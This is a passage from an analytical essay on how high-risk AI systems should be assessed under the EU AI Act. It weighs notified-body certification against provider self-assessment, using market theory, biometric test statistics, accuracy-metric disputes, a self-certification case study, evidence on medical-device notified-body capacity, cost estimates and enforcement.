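Testing companies objected to internal control for high-risk systems while the AI Act was still a draft. In its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022) for a Bundestag hearing, the TÜV-Verband said a provider's own declaration was insufficient and called for a notified body to examine every high-risk system, including those in public services. The association added in its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) that notified bodies generally need full access to the source code and the training or validation data.

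The TÜV-Verband argues that a notified body has no stake in the result because it neither builds nor uses the system. Notified bodies also have specialist staff and test equipment, which manufacturers in other sectors often lack. EU law already requires outside assessment of lifts and many medical devices, and the association sees no reason to be more lenient with AI that can do comparable harm. Its member companies would do much of this work, and the providers would pay them, so the claim that they have no stake needs more support than the association gives it.

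Some supporters of independent certification have no commercial stake in testing. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* calls for independent audits because reliance on technical standards and internal assessment may shift regulatory power to private actors. Outside audits would only partly address that concern, since many notified bodies are also private companies. The *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, asks for assessment by independent testing centres.

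### What buyers cannot see

The economic argument starts from the fact that a seller knows more about a product than its buyers do. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, apply research on certification in other industries to AI. They distinguish between choosing a good supplier and checking afterwards that it keeps its promises. Both problems are acute for AI because the systems are complex and users rarely have the data or expertise to examine them.

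A recruiter watching a demonstration of the Milan company's CV-ranking software can see how fast it works and whether the screens make sense. But any tendency to underrate people who changed careers would show only across thousands of applications. Cihon and colleagues call this a credence attribute, meaning one that outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost. Only someone with inside information can check other qualities, such as how thoroughly the company tested the software before release. The researchers call these Potemkin attributes.

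The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose that carefully built ranking software is worth €100,000 to a recruiter and costs €80,000 to supply, while carelessly built software is worth €40,000 and costs €30,000. If half the products are carefully built and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, €70,000. Careful suppliers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Only carelessly built software remains, and buyers pay no more than €40,000 for it.

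A reliable certificate would let the careful supplier charge up to €100,000 again, which leaves at most €20,000 to pay for certification. The remedy fails if certification costs more than that, or if careless suppliers can get the certificate too.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make this argument about today's AI market in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in responsible AI, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and measures investors' beliefs about themselves. It supports the claim that investors have trouble judging AI companies, but it does not show that they would pay more for a certified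 one.

Certification can avoid two problems with relying on companies to publish more information. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and potential litigants material to use against it, while a rival that publishes little avoids these risks. Buyers also cannot verify what a company chooses to publish. A certifier can examine confidential evidence and publish only its conclusion.

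Certificates can spread without a law requiring them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, which became nearly compulsory in practice after large business customers began to demand it from suppliers. For AI, they propose certificates in tiers, with the higher tiers requiring evidence of actual benefit to users. That goes far beyond what the AI Act requires, and they say no mature measures of benefit exist yet.

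It is harder to show that certification improves what companies do. Cihon and colleagues report studies finding that companies certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, more often had environmental management practices in place, and that companies with these practices performed better. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

The testing industry cites its own 2022 market study, in which an accredited laboratory tested 120 electrical consumer products bought in seven EU countries. BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that 85 of them failed to comply with the relevant standards. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) explains that the study looked at products sold on the maker's declaration alone. A failure rate of 71% is a serious warning about self-declaration, even from an interested party. But the study alone does not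 show how many certified products would have failed the same tests, and software may differ from electrical consumer products.

### Why supporters insist on accreditation

A recruiter who cannot judge the software probably cannot judge the certifier either, and a careless certifier is quicker and cheaper than a careful one. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. Unfounded certificates would lead people to trust bad systems and would discredit sound certificates.

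Supporters rely on accreditation to prevent this. The TÜV-Verband told the Bundestag that official recognition and accreditation secure a testing body's neutrality, and that the state monitors it continuously. TIC Council, the industry's world association, calls independence, impartiality, technical competence and confidentiality "non-negotiable" in its *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026). The council wants these principles to keep applying when certifiers use AI in their own work. Its members may use AI to screen documents or spot defects, but the accredited organisation stays responsible for the decision, and the council considers fully automating that decision unacceptable for now.

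Accreditors inspect certifiers' files and watch their staff at work, so they are well placed to catch a certifier issuing a certificate to a system that does not meet the criteria. Cihon and colleagues call this problem symbol-substance decoupling. They call it means-ends decoupling when a system meets every criterion but the criteria do not serve their purpose. Accreditors are unlikely to notice this second problem because they generally take the scheme's aims as given.

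Supporters also disagree with legislators about how deep an assessment should go. Cihon and colleagues conclude from earlier research that assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and repeat the assessment over time. TÜV AUSTRIA's *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024) rejects certificates based only on "paper audits" for high-risk AI and calls for assessors to examine how the system functions and performs. TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) had already complained that both the draft Act and the standards committees treated real functional guarantees as unrealistic and too complex. The certifier BSI (2026) objected when a text of the Digital Omnibus dropped references to dataset testing for AI in regulated products. Even the Act's notified-body procedure is rather weak by this measure, because a notified body satisfied with the provider's tests need not run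 its own.

Accreditors can also become a bottleneck. In *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), the TÜV-Verband describes national accreditors that do not yet accept applications in a new field, have not finished their assessment criteria or lack qualified assessors. An exception lets a testing company apply abroad if its home accreditor is unable to do the job, but it is unclear who decides that. The association wants each accreditor to publish which services it can deliver, and testing companies to be able to apply abroad without permission whenever the service they need is missing at home.

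The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also worries that overly demanding accreditation may keep out start-ups with better testing methods, but that certificates lose their value if accreditation is too easy to get.

### Which kinds of certification suit machine learning

Certifiers can examine different things. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) distinguishes certifying the software from certifying the whole person or process that uses it to make decisions. For the software, a scheme can prescribe how developers design it, or set requirements for its outputs and leave the design to them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction between process-based certification, where assurance comes from following a prescribed development process, and property-based certification, where the applicant demonstrates that the finished product has a set of properties.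 Most current standards in certified industries are process-based. In property-based certification, it is difficult to prove that the chosen properties cover everything that matters.

In *Certification systems for machine learning*, Matus and Veale (2022) look to sustainability schemes, such as those for agricultural commodities, as a model for certification. Much of the early work on AI standards took place in bodies like the IEEE, an engineers' association known for its networking standards. Manufacturers follow these standards because devices that don't meet them can't connect to other devices. Matus and Veale point out that machine learning developers lack this incentive, since a biased model runs as well as a fair one. Companies will therefore conform to AI standards only if customers, regulators or someone else makes them.

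They find a closer parallel in the qualities that sustainability schemes certify. A buyer cannot tell from a coffee bean how much the farm paid its workers. Similarly, a finished model reveals little about how its developers collected the data or how much carbon dioxide its training emitted. Coffee and AI also both have long supply chains, often with the worst conditions farthest from the buyer. A company in one country may label the data for a model that a second company trains and a third builds into a product.

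Testing the finished product reveals little about qualities like these, so a certifier would have to trace the work back through the suppliers. Testing is the better method when the task has a right answer and wrong answers cause the harm, as with the Hamburg gate. If the harm depends mainly on what people do with the output, someone has to assess the deployer. A certificate for the stadium cameras, for instance, cannot show how stewards in a particular stadium will treat a person the cameras have flagged.

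Schemes also have to keep up with the technology. Cihon and colleagues recommend combining lasting criteria for how developers work, such as ethics training, with technical criteria that change as methods improve. Ethics training is easy to certify, but it is weak evidence that a system works. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that effective schemes in other sectors are transparent, adaptable and interoperable. European standards bodies have begun to fit AI into the existing framework. Their technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 covers how ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, could apply to high-risk AI (outlined in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*).

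### How an accredited laboratory tests face recognition

Accredited testing of AI is most mature in biometrics, which suits testing because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Before sending its airport gate to an accredited laboratory, the Hamburg company would check that the laboratory's scope of accreditation includes the relevant standards. The ISO/IEC 19795 series covers how to test and report biometric performance. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the detection of fakes, such as a printed photograph or a mask held up to the camera. These standards describe how to measure performance, but the certification scheme sets the pass marks.

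The laboratory then writes a test plan. It could run the matching software on stored photographs, which is cheap and easy for another laboratory to repeat but does not test the gate's camera and lighting. It could observe real travellers in Lyon, but it would not always know who they were. For a complete gate, the usual compromise is a scenario test, in which volunteers walk through a mock-up of the terminal. The plan fixes the software version, the mix of volunteers, the number of tries per person and the matching threshold (the similarity score above which the gate opens). The laboratory has to set the threshold beforehand, because raising it keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine travellers.

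Suppose the camera fails to take a usable picture of 3% of genuine travellers, and the software wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. The company could truthfully advertise a matching error of 1%, and the software alone would meet the scheme's 2% limit. But the gate fails the limit because it turns away 3% of genuine travellers plus 1% of the remaining 97%, or 3.97%.

The laboratory makes several types of fake and calculates the success rate of each type separately. If it tries five types 150 times each, and the gate accepts 15 silicone masks and nothing else, the average success rate is 2%, but the rate for silicone masks is 10%. The higher figure is the one that matters, because an attacker will choose the type that works. The laboratory also counts how many genuine faces the gate treats as fake, because a gate could stop every mask by rejecting everyone. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover attackers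 who feed a forged video directly into the software. A 2024 European specification, CEN/TS 18099, does, so a buyer worried about such attacks has to check for a separate test.

### How many people a test needs

A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If a system errs with probability p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, a laboratory can report with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than 0.99%.

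That result applies to the volunteers as a whole. If the 300 people came from ten age groups of equal size, each group would have only 30 trials, and the bound for each would be 9.5%. To show a rate below 1% for every group, the laboratory needs 300 error-free trials in each, or 3,000 in all. If it wants to be 95% confident in all ten results at once, a standard correction raises the number to 528 per group, or 5,280 in all. Combining characteristics, such as age with sex and skin tone, multiplies the number of groups. ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how to measure differences in performance between demographic groups.

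A small test also often fails good systems. A gate with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Even a gate with a rate of 0.1% has only about a 5% chance of doing so in all ten groups. A sensible plan therefore allows for some errors and uses more trials. With one error, the laboratory needs 473 trials to show a rate below 1%.

All these figures assume independent trials. Ten attempts by one volunteer are not independent, because a face that is hard for the gate to match will probably cause errors every time. Impostor tests have the same problem on a larger scale. A laboratory can compare 300 people with one another in 44,850 pairs, but each person appears in 299 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 44,850 independent pairs would. Testing ten groups separately against the gate's impostor limit would raise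 the requirement from 30,000 error-free attempts to 300,000. Laboratories cannot recruit on that scale, so for very low error rates they depend on large collections of stored images and on statistical methods that account for the same person appearing in many pairs.

The final report identifies the exact version and settings tested, describes the volunteers, and gives the counts with their uncertainty, so a reader can see whether a group had 30 members or 3,000. The TIC Council warns that without agreed measurement methods and a common treatment of uncertainty, laboratories will produce results that nobody can compare. The warning is about new digital technologies in general, including the sensors the Council's members use, but it applies equally to tests of AI.

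Few high-risk systems are as easy to test as the gate. With the CV-ranking software, for example, nobody finds out how the applicants ranked last would have done in the job, so a laboratory has no correct rankings to compare with the software's.

### National programmes

Accreditation has advanced furthest for certifiers of AI management systems, who check an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Programmes for testing AI products are more varied, and most do not accredit anyone.

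| Country | Programme | Date | Role of outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NVLAP, the laboratory accreditation programme of the standards agency NIST, has a section for biometrics | In operation for more than a decade | Accredited laboratories test biometric products |
| United Kingdom | Government roadmap for third-party AI assurance | September 2025 | The government prefers to start by certifying or registering individual professionals |
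| Singapore | AI Verify, a testing framework with software tools; a pilot that matched testing firms with companies using AI | May 2022; February 2025 | Firms test real applications, without special accreditation |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Providers of high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain certification beforehand |
| India | Standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI, from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre | July 2023 | Voluntary; the developer or an independent auditor can apply it |
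| China | Security requirements for generative AI services (TC260-003) | February 2024 | The provider assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor |

Germany works within the EU system, but some details depend on a national implementing law. In its lobbying entry *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025), TÜV-Verband lists legal certainty for notified bodies, including on accreditation, among its aims. In its own lobbying entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), TÜV Rheinland asks for workable designation procedures and a rapid build-up of testing capacity.

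Of the programmes in the table, the American one comes closest to what supporters of accredited certification want, but it covers only one field. The British government considered accrediting AI assurance companies but decided it was too early because the standards for assessing them were not mature enough, which is a real difficulty for supporters.

China's 2024 requirements for generative AI show that a government can set numerical limits if it is willing to decide which answers are acceptable. Assessors ask a service at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The rules define acceptability largely through a list of prohibited content, some of it political. Even if a laboratory applied such a test competently and impartially, many people elsewhere would still reject the criteria.

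### The objection that accuracy has no neutral measure

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that measuring accuracy requires four choices that involve value judgements: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and what result is good enough. They dispute the usual view among supporters of certification that accuracy is easy to assess compared with fairness.

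For example, the makers of an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, advertised 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always returned "no melanoma" could be about as accurate without detecting a single case.

A made-up comparison shows how much the metric matters. Two detectors examine 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas.

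| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Healthy moles wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | 44% | 20% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 80% | 98% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates on melanomas and on healthy moles) | 89.5% | 97.0% |

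Detector A has higher accuracy, precision and F1, while Detector B has higher recall and balanced accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.0% accurate, which is higher than either detector. Choosing between A and B means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. A does less harm if that number is below about 17, and B does less harm if it is above. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even using such a number is a moral choice, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

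Developers often try to give the test set the same proportions of men and women, age groups and so on as the full data. Matching several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset. Approximate methods can get each proportion right but leave some combinations, such as Black women, poorly represented. Whoever chooses which characteristics to balance therefore determines which groups' errors the test is likely to reveal.

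Setting the threshold is the most obvious value judgement of the four. A developer might compare the software with an average dermatologist or with the best one. Software that replaces a specialist's annual check of high-risk patients should probably do better than the specialist. A lower threshold may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the uses the AI Act covers. They expect the planned European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the difficult choices to providers.

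Supporters of certification reply that a certificate does not need a neutral measure if it states the choices behind the result. Somebody has to choose the requirements for any product. The certificate for Detector B could record that it found 98 of 100 melanomas and wrongly flagged 4% of healthy moles, with the confidence intervals and a description of the patients in the test. A hospital with few dermatologists might reject it because of the 400 false alarms, while another might buy it based on the same figures. The critics themselves recommend that providers report metrics separately, document the value judgements behind them and disclose how they chose the test data.

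The reply works well for professional buyers who can read such a certificate, but the AI Act supports it only partly. Providers must justify their metrics in the technical documentation, which goes to authorities and notified bodies but not to the public. Deployers receive accuracy figures in the instructions, but the notified body's certificate need not explain why those figures were chosen. The patients whose melanomas the software might miss usually see none of these documents and have no say in whether one missed cancer should count as ten false alarms or twenty.

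## The case for assessment by the provider itself

The European Union left most assessment of high-risk systems to providers, rather than adopting the TÜV-Verband's proposal that a notified body should examine every system. The European Commission explained the reasons in its 2021 impact assessment for the draft Act. It had considered requiring third-party assessment for all high-risk systems, but thought internal checks reasonable because regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is just about to be accumulated". It kept third-party assessment mainly for AI in products that already underwent it, and for remote biometric identification where no harmonised standards existed.

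The Commission's argument depends on strong enforcement after sale. Public authorities were to investigate systems already on the market, demand documents and source code, order corrections and impose fines. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act does not adopt a model in which a public authority evaluates and authorises high-risk systems.

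In the European Commission's public consultation, 28% of respondents supported third-party assessment and 21% supported self-assessment, while 62% wanted a combination of checks before and after market entry. Business respondents preferred self-assessment to third-party assessment. The US Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that a new conformity assessment regime would be "a significant bottleneck". It expected many small companies to avoid high-risk uses or sell their products outside Europe.

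Companies again raised concerns about the burden of compliance before the Digital Omnibus. In autumn 2025, the European Commission received 513 responses from a wide range of organisations to its call for evidence, and 106 from a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies. It reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs. The resulting law gave providers more time but left internal control as the default.

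### What the provider knows and can change

A provider has the training data, the code and the records of what went wrong during development, much of which an outside assessor has to reconstruct from documents. The provider can also fix the problems it finds. If an engineer at the Milan company discovers that its software underrates people who changed careers, the company can start retraining the model at once, whereas a notified body could only refuse a certificate and explain why.

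*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tests this approach on a facial emotion recognition system. In ISO's terms, such self-certification is a first-party assessment, not a certification. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story on the screen changes with the emotions the software detects. The assessment used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

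The researchers had already applied the catalogue to the original software, EmoPy. Because no one was still developing it, they could list its faults but not correct them. For the new study, they rebuilt the model to behave as much like the original as possible, then improved it and repeated the assessment for reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the researchers did not have time to assess them.

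The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and classified 53.9% of the validation images correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and further tests showed that even when the model was right, it gave its answer a probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would give if it treated all four emotions as equally likely. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.39. The photographs also came without information on age, gender or race, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

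The researchers made three main changes:

- They replaced the network, which had about 1,700 adjustable parameters, with one that had over 300,000, and changed how they trained it.
- They added a third collection of photographs, which brought the total to 23,630, and made altered copies that imitated poor light, blur, hair across the face and head coverings.
- They labelled the photographs by gender, race and age group, with the help of software that estimates these characteristics from a face.

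The improved model reached 68.2% accuracy, above the minimum of 60%. Its average confidence rose to 78.7% and its entropy fell to 0.53. It was right for 69.8% of female faces and 66.2% of male faces. Accuracy was nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American faces, and the researchers considered these gaps acceptable. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

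Accuracy was only 45.6% for people over 70, compared with more than 68% for people under 70. The researchers left this gap because they could not find more training photographs of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses. Their decision may be sensible for an art installation, but it shows how much freedom a provider has when it judges its own results. The researchers would have had to justify the decision to an outside assessor, who might have accepted the same explanation.

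The improvement in reliability is also less clear than it looks. The researchers changed the evaluation images along with the model, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Higher confidence alone also does not make a model reliable, because its confidence should match its accuracy. If 78.7% is the model's average confidence over all its answers, the model is now overconfident, since only 68.2% of those answers are right.

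Autischer and colleagues say that their assessment falls short of the legal procedure. The necessary harmonised standards were not available, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither such a standard nor a substitute for the procedure in the Act. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a declaration of conformity. It would first have to check that the Act does not prohibit the use, since the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Until standards or common specifications are available, an emotion recognition system must also be assessed by a notified body.

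The study supports the argument about the provider's knowledge. By testing the model, the researchers found a fault that its documentation had not revealed, and they were able to correct it because they controlled the code. They also found that writing the documentation during development made it more accurate. But they were academics with no product to sell, and they published the weak result for older people. A company with a launch date has more reason to stop testing once the results look good.

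### How scarce outside assessors are

Medical devices are the easiest test of the Commission's claim that auditing expertise was scarce. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, requires a notified body to assess many devices. The sector had decades of experience with outside assessment, so one might expect AI to do worse.

The number of notified bodies has grown steadily. The figures up to 2023 come from *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association. The later figures come from two official surveys, one by the European Commission (2025) and the other by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners. They include bodies designated only for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

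| Year | Designated notified bodies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 |
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 36 |
| 2023 | 42 |
| March 2025 | 51 |
| Early 2026 | 53 |

Even so, certification has lagged behind demand. By February 2025 manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the MDR. Notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to a summary of the official figures in *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*.

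Team-NB's members had issued 5,727 certificates by the end of 2023, 11,292 by the end of 2024 and 16,453 by the end of 2025, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. Annual output fell from about 5,600 new certificates in 2024 to 5,200 in 2025, even though demand remained high. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports 25,978 applications to these members by the end of 2025, roughly 9,500 more than the certificates they had issued. At the 2025 rate, working through the difference would take nearly two years even if nobody else applied.

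Manufacturers also wait a long time for each certificate. *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN, reports that 60% of notified bodies took an average of 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract to issue a certificate covering both the quality management system and the product. Another 29% took 19 to 24 months. The Milan company might release several versions of its CV-ranking software in that time.

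The number of notified bodies can overstate their capacity. Of the 41 in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates and 33 had each issued fewer than 300. A designated body may also be unable to assess software in depth. Industry experts consulted for the Commission's 2021 study said that notified bodies for medical devices did not offer type examination of software because of time, cost and a lack of specific expertise.

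A shortage of assessors is not the only cause of the delay. According to IPN, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the processing time and notified bodies for 42%. Notified bodies most often refused applications for being incomplete (39%) or outside the scope of their designation (26%). Supporters of outside assessment can fairly argue that a company whose file is too incomplete for a notified body would also be a poor judge of its own product.

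A shortage of assessors can also sustain itself. Testing companies have little reason to hire and train AI assessors if the law requires outside assessment for few systems, and legislators then cite the shortage as a reason not to require it for more. The number of medical device notified bodies nearly tripled in about five years because the law created demand for them. The shortage is therefore a good argument for starting with internal control, but a weaker one for keeping it permanently. The Commission referred to an "early phase" in its reasoning, and the Act lets it extend outside assessment later.

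### Cost and delay

The Commission's impact assessment and the study behind it give quite different estimates of the cost per system. Both assume an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Cost | Impact assessment | Supporting study |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €29,277 a year |
| Outside assessment of one system | €3,000–7,500 | €16,800–23,000, including the company's own paperwork |
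| New quality management system and one product, with audits | Not estimated | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year |
| Upgraded quality management system and one product, with audits | Not estimated | €117,750–174,800, then €71,400 a year |

The first row shows where the difference comes from. The study added up five items: €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. In the impact assessment, the Commission left out human oversight because users would bear that cost, and robustness and accuracy because a competent company would pay for them anyway. It then reduced the remaining €10,780 by about a third to account for other work companies already do.

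The cost of a quality management system caused a public dispute. The study estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay between €264,400 and €401,450 in the first year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that including quality management would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had it. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, also called the estimate for small companies too high. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission excluded some of the study's cost categories, so its impact assessment and the study have to be read as separate sources.

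The large figures overstate what a company would save by avoiding a notified body, because internal control also requires a quality management system and the company has to pay for most of these items either way. Of the €193,000 to €330,050 in the table, €68,100 to €105,150, or about a third, goes to outside auditors and reviewers. This includes €32,550 to audit an information security system, which the study treats as likely good practice. Another €9,000 of the yearly cost pays for the outside audit. These are still large sums for a small company, but much less than €400,000.

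All these numbers are rough. The quality management figures come mainly from one expert at Philips, who based them on his experience with medical devices, although six of the 11 workshop participants surveyed considered them the most realistic. The study assumed an hourly wage of €32, which most experts at the workshop thought was too low for AI specialists. They also expected testing to cost more than estimated, at least in the first years, because no common procedures existed.

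The study did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry, which it called a major opportunity cost. Delay may matter more than the fees. If a useful diagnostic system waits a year for its certificate, patients go without it and the company earns nothing from it. Companies may also drop products. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Some of those products may have been unsafe or little used, so the figure does not show how much patients lost.

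Skipping outside assessment can also cause delays if buyers do not trust the product. In its impact assessment, the Commission gave the example of hospitals that were slow to adopt AI for diagnosing COVID-19 from CT scans because they were reluctant to use uncertified technology.

### Liability and checks after sale

Supporters of internal control argue that a provider has good reason to assess its system honestly because it remains responsible if the system causes harm. A notified body's certificate does not transfer that responsibility. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker.

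The argument is weaker for harm to people's rights. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of a job offer. An applicant whom the Milan company's software ranked unfairly would first have to find out what had happened, then rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. In 2021 the Commission planned a separate law on liability for AI to help victims, but it later withdrew the proposal.

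The main objection to internal control is that companies will do it badly if nobody checks. In the testing industry's study of electrical products sold on the maker's declaration, 71% failed, which gives the objection some support. Supporters reply that authorities can concentrate on suspicious systems and impose penalties large enough to deter other companies, whereas notified bodies spend most of their time on products that would have been safe anyway.

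Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In both cases the higher amount is the maximum, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower.

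A rough calculation shows how much deterrence depends on inspections. Suppose the Milan company has a turnover of €5 million and could save €29,277 by ignoring the requirements. Its maximum fine would be €150,000, so in purely financial terms the risk is worth taking unless the chance of a maximum fine exceeds about one in five. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough to outweigh the same saving. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which might hurt a company with one product more than the fine, but that threat also depends on inspections.

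The European Commission estimated in 2021 that supervision would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on existing structures. Even if all 27 states employed 25 people, the EU would have only 675. The Commission's study assumed that a notified body would need about 50 hours to examine an average system. An official who did nothing else could examine about 40 systems a year to that depth, so a country with one official could check very few of the systems on its market.

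These estimates predate the Act, but later evidence also suggests that the authorities started slowly. Their late designation was one reason for the Digital Omnibus. When the Commission proposed that law in November 2025, it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission, for its new supervisory work and a testing programme for companies. Ahern points out that member states must promote innovation and advise companies as well as supervise them and enforce the law. They must also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Experience in finance shows that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only a few companies.

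Authorities also need to know which products to investigate. With many consumer products, they learn this from accidents and complaints. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that people may not notice when an AI system violates their rights, and often cannot prove it when they do. A rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, so the authority in Milan may never receive a complaint about the ranking software.

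The EU's public database of high-risk systems can partly make up for this, because authorities can use it to choose systems to check without waiting for complaints. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for systems in sensitive areas that their providers had judged not to be high-risk, because it considered the burden disproportionate. The final law kept the requirement, so authorities can still find these providers.

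## The case against settling rights questions through technical standards

Once the Commission has cited standards for high-risk systems, the Milan company checking its own CV-ranking software and a notified body examining the Tallinn stadium cameras could both use them. Even a careful assessor cannot make up for a standard that requires too little, so some critics care more about who writes the standards than about who checks the systems.

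The CE marking has long shown that products such as toys meet safety rules, but according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, nobody had used it to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Engineers can test how much weight a trampoline holds, but they cannot determine by testing how much worse women may do than men in a ranking of job applicants before it counts as discrimination, or how closely a recruiter must check the ranking for human oversight to be adequate.

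Critics argue that private committees have no mandate to settle rights questions, that committee members often lack competence in rights law, and that the people a standard affects cannot easily read or contest it. These objections are separate, since adding more human rights lawyers to a committee would improve its competence without giving it a mandate, and publishing every draft would not help with either.

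### How a European AI standard is made

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with one based on the final law. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, created in June 2021, is responsible for the work.

National standards bodies appoint experts to the committee, and these experts draft the texts in working groups and try to reach consensus. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, and in February 2026 the Commission said that seven were registered. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had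 reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry. They then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission compares the adopted text with the Act and with its own request and, if the text is satisfactory, cites it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard are then presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

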